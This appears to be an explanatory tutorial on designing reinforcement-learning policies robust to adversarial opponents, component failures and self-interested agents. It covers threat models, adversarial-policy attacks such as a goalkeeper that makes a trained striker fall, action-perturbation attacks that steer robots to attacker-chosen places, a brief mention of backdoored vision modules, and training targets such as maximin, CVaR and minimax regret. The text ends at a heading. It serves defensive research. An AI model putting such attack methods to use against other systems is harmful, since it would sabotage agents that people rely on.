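# Designing learners that withstand adversarial policies, random component failures and agents with other goals

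## What can go wrong for a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, by trial and error, to make a series of decisions. The program, called the agent, receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action or into probabilities of actions. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) lists autonomous driving, negotiation and automated trading among the applications of reinforcement learning. These settings are full of other agents and parts that wear out. The design problem is to train a policy that keeps working when another agent tries to make it fail, when a component breaks, or when something it relies on serves someone else's goal.

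### One learner

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which fits on one line:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of states the world can be in and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the world got there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish, the rewards add up to the return:

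G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the discount with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 then counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. Ordinary training seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G over all the chance events in the world and in the policy.

An agent often cannot observe the state directly. A robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead, and doors in different places may look the same but require different turns. The policy then works better if it uses a history of observations instead of only the latest one.

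Q-learning, one of the oldest training methods, shows how trial and error becomes a policy. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new estimate based on one more step of experience, and α sets how far the entry moves. The policy takes the action with the highest entry. Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, and in large problems a neural network replaces the table. All these methods learn only from situations that occurred during training, so the entry for a state that never came up is never corrected.

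### Several agents

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out a limit of this model. In a Markov decision process any other agent can only be part of the environment, which means that its behaviour never changes. A Markov game removes the restriction:

(N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, γ)

Now N agents act at the same time. Each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and reward Rᵢ, and the next state depends on all their actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, R₁ = −R₂, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a common-reward game, all the Rᵢ are the same. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the rewards, and the agents may have reason to cooperate at one moment and compete at the next.

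A little algebra shows why this matters to somebody who trained a policy in isolation. With two agents, the world that agent 1 faces has the transition probabilities

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the other agent's actions a₂, and π₂ is the other agent's policy. So π₂ sits inside the learner's world. If the other agent changes its behaviour after training ends, the learner is in effect in a new environment, even though the physics, the rules and the learner's own software are exactly as before.

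The cooperative team is the common-reward case in which each member receives only its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a decentralised, partially observable Markov decision process with a single reward R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) for the whole team, where each member must act on its own observation history. The solution is a joint policy made up of one local policy per member. Since the members cannot see everything their teammates see or do, each local policy depends on many assumptions about the others. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, point out that most successful methods of this kind assume every agent reliably carries out the actions its learned policy prescribes.

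### An odd goalkeeper, a seized motor and a rival's robot

MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a penalty shoot-out between two simulated humanoid robots. The striker has had long training and plays competently, but when the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, the striker dances sideways, stamps its feet, waves an arm and falls over. Gleave's group trained the goalkeeper against this one striker and rewarded it only for winning, and it learned to drop to the ground. It has no access to the striker's sensors or software, and can influence the striker only through the body movements the striker observes. The goalkeeper's behaviour is called an adversarial policy, and the striker is its victim. The striker fails even though a goalkeeper lying on the floor should be about the easiest opponent it could face. According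 to the article, developers typically train and test such players in the same environment, so this kind of weakness can go unnoticed unless someone looks for it.

The second threat is random component failure. Suppose a robot arm has learned to stack boxes, and its elbow motor seizes halfway through a shift. The policy continues to output elbow commands, but they no longer have any effect, so the action that enters P is not the one the policy chose. Within seconds the arm is in postures that never occurred in training. Another policy could probably finish the job more slowly with the shoulder and wrist, but training with a working elbow gave the learner no reason to find it. A failure can also disrupt the rest of a team. If four robots are carrying a table and one stalls, the other three have policies that depend on the fourth to keep walking.

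The third threat is an agent with other goals, which can make a policy fail even when nothing is broken and nobody is attacking. For example, delivery robots from two companies might share a charging bay at a depot. One company trained its robots only among copies of themselves, which give way to whichever has the lowest battery. The other company's robots are self-interested: they earn reward only for their own parcels, and they occupy the bay whenever that saves them time. Outside interests can also enter through a supplied component, such as a vision module in which somebody has planted a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in view.

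### How the threats respond to the learner

Rock-paper-scissors can reproduce all of this, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The learner first faces a faulty machine that picks its moves at random, then a self-interested player whose sponsor gives it 3 extra points each time it plays paper, and then an adversary who knows the learner's policy and wants it to lose. The learner's expected score per round against each opponent is as follows.

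| Opponent | Learner always plays rock | Learner always plays scissors | Learner plays each move with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player paid to play paper | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Adversary | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first column, the sponsored player looks like an adversary because both beat the learner every round. When the learner switches to scissors, the adversary moves to rock, but the sponsored player stays with paper because it gets 2 points for losing with paper and only 1 for winning with rock. The faulty machine does the same thing whatever the learner does, so being predictable never hurts the learner against it.

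A random fault occurs regardless of the learner's weaknesses, an adversary seeks them out, and a self-interested agent harms the learner only where doing so serves its own goals. The difference grows with the size of the task. Suppose a policy has a weakness that shows in one state out of a thousand, and a random fault strikes one step in a hundred, independently of the state. The two coincide about once in 100,000 steps, which a designer may well accept. An adversary who can steer play towards the weak state may make the two coincide in every episode. The adversary also has time to search for weaknesses because, as Gleave and colleagues observe, developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

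Changing the incentives can help against a self-interested agent, but it does nothing against a true adversary. Removing the sponsor's 3 points, for example, also removes the agent's preference for paper. But the remaining game is zero-sum, and a player who simply wants to win it is the learner's adversary, so the choice of which incentives to remove matters a good deal.

The boundaries between these categories are not perfectly sharp. A motor is more likely to seize under a heavy load, which may be when seizing does the most harm. This still counts as a random fault, because the harm does not cause the motor to seize, and retraining the policy does not make the motor fail in a new harmful way.

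As the last column of the table shows, mixing the moves evenly protects the learner against every opponent but gives up the point per round that scissors would have won from the sponsored player. In the small two-player game that Littman used as his demonstration, the optimal policy is probabilistic. A cooperative team doesn't need to be unpredictable, and Amato notes that at least one of the best joint policies is always deterministic.

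### Reliability and security

The older engineering distinction between reliability and security covers part of this. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers, attributes the difference to the presence of an adversary. Someone designing for reliability assumes that some things will go wrong at some point, while someone designing for security has to assume that an opponent may be trying to make them go wrong at whatever moment suits the opponent.

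One example is an electronic door lock in a power cut. A lock that opens when the power fails ("fail safe") lets people leave the building, but it also admits any burglar who can cut the power. A lock that stays shut ("fail secure") keeps the burglar out but may trap people inside. According to NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin on the buildings of the US National Institutes of Health, both terms describe the outside of the door, and most electromechanical locks let people walk out at any time. Some high-security doors do lock on the inside as well. The bulletin recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, except where somebody may need to get in quickly during an emergency. Treating entry and exit separately therefore resolves part of the conflict, but a door that opens from the outside for a fire crew during a power cut also opens for a burglar.

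A safeguard against component failure can give an opponent a way to disable the learner. An emergency stop that halts a robot whenever its sensor readings look unlike anything in training is sensible if an elbow joint seizes. In a contest, however, an opponent can trigger the stop deliberately. A goalkeeper can lie on the floor to produce strange readings, and the striker will stand still. Conversely, guarding against an adversary can make a robot worse at ordinary work. Mguni and colleagues argue that training against an adversary who opposes the learner at every step often produces overly pessimistic policies. A warehouse robot that guards against sabotage in every movement will move fewer boxes. Some measures protect against both malice and accidents. Adkins and colleagues describe Google's rule that a second person must approve sensitive operations, which stops a malicious insider and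 also catches honest mistakes.

### Where the ideas came from, and the order of work

A self-interested agent is neither broken nor hostile, and to deal with it the field turned to game theory, one of four sources of its ideas. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game of the simplest kind has a minimax solution, in which each player does as well as possible against the opponent's best reply. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley extended the theory to games that move from state to state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits him with the first existence proof for the zero-sum case, and Fink with the extension to many players and general-sum rewards. Littman brought these games into machine learning, at first because he wanted a program to learn a video game called "sumo", as he recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov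 games that people play"*. The second source, fault-tolerant computing, supplied redundancy and the practice of stating how many parts may fail before the whole does. The third, robust control, is the engineering of controllers for machines whose behaviour the designer knows only roughly, and it supplied the practice of preparing for the worst case in a stated range. The youngest source is the study of adversarial examples. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to see could make image classifiers err, and by 2017 Sandy Huang and colleagues had shown that altering a single pixel per frame could make a trained Pong player lose. The example of the goalkeeper on the floor belongs to this line of research, though the goalkeeper disrupts its opponent with its body rather than with altered pixels.

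A designer facing all of these threats starts by writing a threat model, a formal statement of who or what may deviate, what it can change and how often, and what information and goals it has. The designer then chooses the learning target, because the policy with the best average return may not have the best worst-case return. Training makes sense only after both steps, and it differs for hostile opponents, broken parts and partners with their own rewards. The designer must also check components from outside for planted behaviour and, if there are several, choose a rule for combining their outputs when some are wrong. These protections can interfere with one another, and most have drawbacks even when nothing fails and nobody attacks, so the designer has to weigh them before choosing a combination. Testing comes last and uses attacks and faults that training did not include. A failure in testing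 may mean that the threat model was incomplete.

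## Writing the threat model

A claim that a policy is robust means little until somebody states what the policy has to survive. A threat model states it by answering five questions:

1. What deviates from its expected behaviour? It may be another agent, a teammate, a sensor, a motor, a communication link or a supplied model.
2. What can it change? The candidates are the learner's observations, the actions that reach the world, the dynamics P, the reward, the messages between agents and the parameters of the policy itself.
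3. How often, or how strongly, can it act? This limit is the budget.
4. What does it know about the learner?
5. What does it want, if it wants anything?

In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) attacked simulated robots that had learned to drive to a goal, and they specified where the attacker acts, what it knows and what it wants. The attacker perturbs the signal between the controller and the motors at every step. It can test attacks on a copy of the policy but cannot read the policy's weights, and it wants the robot to arrive at a place the attacker has chosen.

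Their results are a warning about the fourth question. One version of the attacker saw only the motor commands and the distance to its target. In each 1,000-step episode, it brought the simpler of the two robots to that target about 11 times on average, while the robot reached its own goal about 0.5 times. A version that also saw the robot's sensor readings did so only about 6 times. A perfect attacker could ignore the extra information, so the gap probably reflects how hard the better-informed attackers were to train (results varied widely between runs). Still, a designer who hid the sensor readings for protection would have gained nothing here.

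The three threats lead to different answers:

| Threat | What deviates | What it can change | How often or how strongly | What it knows | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial policy | Another agent in the shared environment | The state, and through it the learner's observations | Every step, within its body's limits and the rules | How the frozen policy acts, from practice against it | The learner's failure |
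| Random component failure | A sensor, motor, link or teammate | Readings, executed actions, dynamics or messages | At some rate, for some duration | Nothing | Nothing |
| Agent or component with other goals | A partner, a rival or a supplied module | Its own actions and messages; in a supplied module, also parameters | Whenever it gains by it | Often the learner's habits | Its own reward, or its maker's |

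The row for random failures needs measurements of how often the part fails and how long it stays broken. An adversary has no natural failure rate to measure, so the designer has to decide what abilities to assume it has.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which a disturbance can affect the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment, at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. They found that current algorithms often fell short on hard tasks even when only one of these was disturbed, and they attribute this partly to policies designed for a single type of disruption. Corrupted rewards mislead a learner only while it is learning, because a frozen policy normally doesn't use rewards.

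### Corrupted observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process for an adversary that changes what the learner sees and leaves the world alone:

(S, A, B, R, P, γ)

The new element is B. For each true state s, B(s) is the set of states that the adversary may show the learner instead. A car whose satellite positioning is a few metres off, for example, may plan a route into a wall. For a fixed policy π, the value under the strongest adversary satisfies

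V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the inner sum runs over next states s′. The false state ŝ appears only inside π, because the reward and the next state still depend on the true state. A designer who knows P and R can find V by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side again and again, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this converges.

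Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. In their three-state example, an adversary that shows the learner the wrong state reduces the ordinary optimal policy's return to zero, while a random policy still earns some return. They also prove that some of these processes have no policy that is best from every starting state, because protecting one state can lower the value of another.

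They do show that the loss is at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities when ŝ replaces s. But for γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, and no policy can lose more than 200 in such a task. The bound is therefore informative only when the probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point. Although it is a poor guarantee of safety, it is a good reason to train policies that react smoothly to small changes in their input.

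### Corrupted actions

An adversary may instead interfere after the learner has chosen. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two such processes. In the probabilistic action-robust process, the adversary's action replaces the learner's with probability α. If π̄ is the adversary's policy, the executed actions follow the mixture

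π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s)

In the noisy action-robust process, the world receives a blend of both actions at every step:

a = (1 − α) b + α b̄, with b drawn from π and b̄ from π̄

In both, the value of π is its expected return against the π̄ that makes this return lowest.

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the learner chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, and α is 0.1. Under replacement, the motor receives 1 on nine steps out of ten, on average, and −1 on the other. Under blending, it receives 0.8 on every step, which is also the average under replacement. Replacement resembles a sudden shove, while blending resembles a robot that is heavier than its designer thought.

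The two also differ in whether the best policy can always be deterministic. Under replacement, the environment executes either the learner's action or the adversary's at each step, so the learner gains nothing by being unpredictable, and Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy always exists. Under blending, the outcome depends on both actions at once, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the best policy may have to randomise.

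The replacement process is a special case of an older model, the robust Markov decision process, in which the learner faces the worst transition probabilities and rewards from a given set. In the replacement process, α alone determines that set. Tessler and colleagues consider this an advantage because the designer doesn't have to write out the set, but they concede that it also limits the process, which cannot represent every worst-case disturbance.

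Lee and colleagues point out that attacking a policy's actions is harder than attacking its observations. A policy whose last action was altered still receives the true state at the next step and can correct course, whereas false observations give it no sign that anything needs correcting.

### Hostile players and faulty teammates

The goalkeeper on the floor fits neither model, because the striker's observations are accurate and its actions are carried out unchanged. A designer whose threat model included only the set B(s) would conclude that no attack had taken place.

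We can model this threat as a Markov game with a hostile player. The earlier formula for P₁ applies with the roles swapped, so the victim's frozen policy becomes part of the attacker's environment. That environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard reinforcement learning can be used to search for the attack. Gleave and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited practice against the victim. The attacker's budget is whatever its body and the rules allow. In their sumo game a player that falls over loses, so the adversary could not win by lying on the floor and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle this opponent. Against two other victims the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary trained opponents did.

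Distributed computing has two standard fault models that can be applied to teams, which *From Byzantine Failures to Crash Failures in Message-Passing Systems* (2015) compares. A process with a crash fault follows its program until it stops. A process with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including stopping, sending different messages to different recipients, or colluding with other faulty processes. If four robots are carrying a table, a crashed robot stands still, while a Byzantine one might tell the robot in front to hurry and the robot behind to wait. Byzantine faults don't have to be malicious. *PISTIS* (2020), a set of protocols for real-time systems, uses the term both for nodes that an attacker has taken over and for nodes with accidental software or hardware faults.

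The broader Byzantine assumption requires more machines. The crash model in the 2015 paper requires fewer than half of the processes to be faulty, and the Byzantine model fewer than a third, so tolerating one fault takes three processes under the crash model and four under the Byzantine model. With only three, according to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), the Byzantine process can report to each of the other two that the other is faulty. A Byzantine model can still limit what attackers can do. *PISTIS* assumes that they cannot alter messages between correct processes, because the messages carry unforgeable signatures. Neither fault model represents incentives, whereas (k,t)-robustness, a notion from game theory, counts k colluding self-interested players separately from t arbitrary ones.

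### How the models nest

A Byzantine process can imitate a crash by stopping, so a protocol that withstands f Byzantine faults also withstands f crashes. Decision processes nest in a similar way. In the replacement process, put a uniform distribution over actions in place of the adversary. With probability α, the learner's action now gives way to a random one, which is a simple model of a faulty actuator. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, studied this process for a different purpose, since many training methods deliberately take random actions in order to explore. They showed that it amounts to an ordinary Markov decision process with

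P_α(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P₀(s′ | s)

R_α(s, a) = (1 − α) R(s, a) + α R₀(s)

where P₀ and R₀ are the transition probabilities and expected reward under the random action. No opponent remains, and any standard algorithm applies. The same substitution works for observations: if a fixed distribution over B(s) chooses the false state, the adversary becomes random sensor noise and the model becomes a partially observable decision process.

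Let D be a set of disturbances, V(π, d) the value of policy π under disturbance d, and q(d) the probability that d occurs. Then

min over d in D of V(π, d) ≤ Σ q(d) V(π, d)

because an average is never lower than its smallest term. If a policy earns at least 6 against everything in D, it also earns at least 6 on average against random faults from D, and the designer doesn't need to know their probabilities. Mguni and colleagues make use of this kinship when they put random and worst-case malfunctions into one fault-switching game.

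The guarantee extends to faults rarer than the budget. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes the adversary as taking over with probability "at most" the stated limit, and a line of algebra shows why this changes nothing in the worst case. For any rate β below α,

(1 − β) π + β π̄ = (1 − α) π + α [ ((α − β)/α) π + (β/α) π̄ ]

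An adversary with rate α can thus reproduce the lower rate by playing the learner's own policy on some of its turns.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The worst-case policy is not necessarily the best one for random faults. Shani and colleagues use the textbook example of an agent walking along a cliff. The shortest path follows the edge, but an agent that sometimes moves at random does better farther inland, at a distance that depends on the kind of fault.

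Suppose a robot can choose between a ledge and a detour. The ledge takes six steps. It earns 10 if the robot arrives and 0 if it falls. The detour always earns 6. At each step on the ledge, one of the robot's four commands would send it over the edge, and the other three are safe. A fault replaces the chosen command with probability 0.1.

| Route | No faults | Random replacement | Worst-case replacement |
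|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 10 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A random replacement is fatal one time in four, so the robot survives the ledge with probability 0.975⁶, or about 0.86. An adversary picks the fatal command whenever it can, which lowers the probability to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the maximin policy takes the detour. Its guarantee of 6 also holds under random faults, but the ledge would have earned 8.6. The inequality compares how one policy performs under two kinds of disturbance, and it does not show which of two policies is better.

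Overestimating a random fault rate is relatively safe. Shani and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for replacement at rate α earns at least as much when the actual rate is lower, though it may earn less than a policy chosen with knowledge of that rate. This result does not hold for Gaussian noise added to the action, where reducing the noise can lower the return.

The minimum over replaced commands does not limit the loss from faults outside D. For example, the robot may earn 0 if the detour leads through a door that can jam. A fault can also fall outside D because of how long it lasts. The adversary replaces the command independently at each step with probability α, so at α = 0.1 it takes over for 20 steps in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰, but a seized elbow joint routinely lasts that long. A policy that is optimal at α = 0.1 therefore has no guarantee for episodes in which the elbow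 seizes.

Designers of self-stabilising systems, which must recover from any starting state, have a separate category for temporary violations of their design assumptions. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Multivalued Consensus* (2023) treats any such violation as a transient fault, which may completely scramble the system's state but leaves the program code intact. The system should then return to correct operation once the violation ends. This is little help for a robot with a seized joint, because that violation doesn't end.

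A trained policy can fall short of its guarantee even against threats inside the set, because the guarantee applies to exact solutions and neural networks only approximate them. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, warn that a team can overfit to the one adversary it trained against and then perform below the maximin value against a different one.

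### Convenient assumptions

Designers often set the adversary's budget to whatever value made training work. Tessler and colleagues tried five values of α between 0.01 and 0.2 on one simulated hopping robot, and scored the resulting policies with altered body masses and no adversary. The replacement process did best between 0.1 and 0.15. They then used 0.1 on other tasks, where it mostly helped. On a pole-balancing task, however, the policy did worse than one from ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the pole to stay up. Tuning α this way is reasonable when the purpose is better training, but it doesn't measure how often a real actuator fails, so a designer who copies 0.1 into a threat model still has no estimate of that rate.

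A budget can also be set in the wrong unit. Gleave and colleagues note that most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning relied on small changes to images. A pedestrian cannot add noise to the pixels of a car's camera, but can walk into the road, which changes many pixels at once. The budget for random faults is better based on failure records, and the budget for an attacker on what the attacker can physically do.

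Another risky assumption is that failures are independent, which is tempting because it makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose a system of four replicas can tolerate one fault, and each replica fails in 1% of trials. Two or more fail together about once in 1,700 trials if failures are independent, but all four fail together once in 100 if they run the same trained network and fail on the same inputs. *Bernoulli Meets PBFT* (2020), a model of fault-tolerant protocols, treats crashes as independent and equally likely for all processes within each phase of the protocol. Yet one of the causes it is meant to cover is congestion under heavy traffic, which seems especially likely to affect many processes at once.

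An attacker that cannot adapt is easy to test against but poses little threat. In a game where one humanoid robot must run past another, Gleave's group found that a blocker moving at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of the time, while a trained adversary won 86%. Retraining the victim protected it against this adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat the retrained victim. A worst-case value is the minimum over attacks once the policy has been chosen, whereas a test against a fixed list of old attacks chooses the attacks first. The threat model should therefore give the attacker a training budget as well as a physical one. Gleave's adversaries trained for 20 million steps, under 3% of the number used to train their victims.

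Assuming that every opponent is hostile can lower a learner's return. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner that assumed this missed the point per round available from the sponsored player. Even a malicious attacker may not want the lowest possible return. Lee and colleagues' attacker, for example, steers the robot to a particular place. Kazari and Dán argue that worst-case training suits neither malfunctions nor agents with other objectives. When a team prepares for only one worst case, their bound on its regret against some other deviation is as large as the gap between full cooperation and the worst sabotage. They instead give each agent a type, which is a private objective about which its teammates hold beliefs. The designer must then supply starting probabilities for the types, which a worst-case model does not require.

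## Choosing what the learner should optimise

A threat model lists what may go wrong, but a training algorithm needs a single score to improve. The learning target is the formula that turns a policy's results under all the listed disturbances into that score. Two designers with the same threat model can end up with different policies because they combine the results differently.

A constructed example shows the differences. A robot shares a job with a partner and must choose a policy before it knows what kind of partner it has. It can Rely on the partner, Check the partner's work, or go Solo. Each entry in the table is the robot's guaranteed return.

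| Policy | Partner works | Partner fails at random | Partner serves its own goal | Partner is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Check | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Solo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the notation used for threat models, each column is a disturbance d in the set D, and each entry is a value V(π, d).

### Expected return

When the designer knows the probability q(d) of each disturbance, the natural target is the average:

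J(π) = Σ q(d) V(π, d)

Suppose the partner fails at random in 10% of jobs. Rely then earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 on average, against 7.8 for Check and 4 for Solo. The exact failure rate hardly matters, since Rely earns more than Check as long as the partner fails in fewer than half of all jobs.

This target assumes that q is right and that the learner's policy doesn't affect q. A q estimated from a motor's maintenance records may nearly meet both conditions. But the 9.4 doesn't include the 0 that Rely earns with a hostile partner, because the designer gave that partner a probability of zero.

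Even when the probabilities are correct, a policy with a good average return can fail disastrously in some cases. Expected return weights each outcome only by its likelihood, so small routine gains can make up for a rare catastrophe. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the example of surgery, where a short path to an organ may run too close to an artery. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, construct a case with five environments. One policy scores 75 in all of them, while each of its five rivals scores 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. If 75 counts as success, only the first policy always succeeds, but at least one rival averages 80 or more whatever the probabilities of the environments.

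A designer who has no probabilities for the cases may weight them equally. Dennis and colleagues trace this "principle of insufficient reason" to Laplace and identify it with domain randomisation, a training method that draws a simulator's settings uniformly at random. In the robot's table, Check does best under equal weights, averaging 5.75 against 4 for each of the others. But the result depends on how the designer counts cases. If the threat model lists the working partner five times, once for each kind of weather, Rely averages 7 and Check 6.9.

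### Maximin

Maximin does without probabilities altogether:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over d in D of V(π, d) ]

The worst entries are 0 for Rely, 2 for Check and 4 for Solo, so the maximin choice is Solo. If the designer leaves the hostile partner out of D, the worst entries become 2, 6 and 4, and the choice is Check. Because a single column can change the choice, a designer who uses maximin has to be very careful about which disturbances to include in D.

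Maximin is a misleading target when some disturbance ruins every policy. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) calls it "ultra-pessimistic" for this reason, citing the statistician Leonard Savage. If the table also included a power cut in which the robot earns 0 whatever it does, all three policies would have a worst case of 0, and maximin would give no reason to prefer any of them. The same problem can arise in training. As Dennis and colleagues point out, an adversary whose only aim is to lower the agent's return has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. The agent learns nothing from those mazes.

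### The worst share of outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure familiar from banking regulation, lies between the average and the worst case. It is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. An equivalent definition shows how it relates to maximin:

CVaR_α(π) = min over ξ of Σ q(d) ξ(d) V(π, d), where 0 ≤ ξ(d) ≤ 1/α and Σ q(d) ξ(d) = 1

An imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ(d), which can be at most 1/α. If chance also affects the course of an episode, the sum runs over whole episodes. When α = 1, the adversary cannot change anything, so CVaR equals expected return. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst outcome with nonzero probability.

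Suppose the partner works with probability 0.7 and is each of the other kinds with probability 0.1. The worst 30% of outcomes then average 2 for Rely, 5 for Check and 4 for Solo, so Check is best at α = 0.3. Rely is best when α is above 0.75, and Solo is best when α is below 0.2. In this example, the designer's choice of α determines the policy.

Like the average, CVaR is unaffected by a hostile partner with probability zero. CVaR can be seen as the average after an adversary reweights the possible cases, but this adversary can only multiply their probabilities and so cannot raise a probability above zero if it starts there.

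A related target is the percentile criterion, which *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes as somewhat less pessimistic than maximin. It ranks policies by their return at a chosen percentile and ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. Under the probabilities above, Check's return at the 15th percentile is 6. It would still be 6 if Check lost 1,000 points with a hostile partner instead of getting 2, but its CVaR at 15% would fall sharply.

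CVaR is also awkward to optimise in long tasks. Whether an outcome belongs to the worst 30% depends on what else could have happened, so a plan that was best at the start may no longer look best halfway through. An influential algorithm published by Chow and colleagues in 2015 deals with this by tracking a current risk level along with the state and updating it after every step. Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can return a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand trace the failure to the algorithm's value for a policy, which can exceed the policy's true CVaR. They also give an example of a task in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for the risk level the designer wants.

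### Minimax regret

A robot that earns 4 with a hostile partner has done as well as it could. If it earns 4 with a working partner, it has wasted 6 points. Regret measures the waste:

Regret(π, d) = [ max over π′ of V(π′, d) ] − V(π, d)

Minimax regret, which Savage introduced in 1951, selects the policy whose largest regret over D is smallest.

| Policy | Works | Fails at random | Own goal | Hostile | Largest regret |
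|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Check | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Solo | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Under minimax regret, the choice is Check. A power cut would add a column of zeros to this table and leave the choice unchanged. This is the main advantage of minimax regret over maximin. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents minimax regret as a less conservative alternative to the worst-case expected value. Minimax regret also guards against relying on one guess about the world. *Restless and Uncertain* (2021) proves, for a class of planning problems in which only the range of each parameter is known, that a policy optimised for one assumed setting of the parameters can have a maximum regret arbitrarily larger than the minimax-regret policy's.

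Dennis and colleagues prove a stronger property for tasks with clear success and failure. Suppose the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure is wider than the spread of returns within either class. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then every minimax-regret policy does too. This is because failing in a solvable environment gives a regret of at least the gap, while the policy that succeeds wherever possible always has a regret smaller than the gap. In their example with five environments, the steady policy has a maximum regret of 25 and each of the others has 100.

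This result can fail when the learner randomises. A learner that picks one of the five rivals at random averages 80 in every environment, so its largest expected regret is 20, compared with 25 for the steady policy, but it fails in one run out of five. The theorem doesn't cover such random choices because their average returns can fall between success and failure. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* notes that minimax-regret policies are often random when the designer allows it, so this gap matters in practice. In the robot's table, no random choice among policies improves on Check.

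Regret can also depend on options the learner never takes. Suppose the robot could set a trap that earns 12 if the partner is hostile and 0 otherwise. The trap raises the regret of every other policy when the partner is hostile, and the largest regrets become 12 for Rely, 10 for Check, 8 for Solo and 10 for the trap. If the robot has to settle on one of the four, it now chooses Solo instead of Check because of a trap it doesn't set.

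Computing regret requires the best achievable return under each disturbance, which the designer rarely knows. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent in the same environments. If that agent is weak, the estimated regret is too low.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem with minimax regret, which is that it can stop an agent from improving. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides, with a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0 where an informed agent would earn 1, and training cannot reduce this regret of 1. In a set of ordinary mazes the reward is 0.9, so regret is at most 0.9. An adversary looking for the highest regret will eventually present only the T-mazes,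 and the agent will stop improving on the others. A policy that solves none of the ordinary mazes can still count as optimal under minimax regret, because its regret on them stays below 1. The proposed remedy is to fix the agent's behaviour in situations that arise in the highest-regret mazes, then minimise the largest regret over the remaining mazes, and repeat until none are left.

### A prior over opponents

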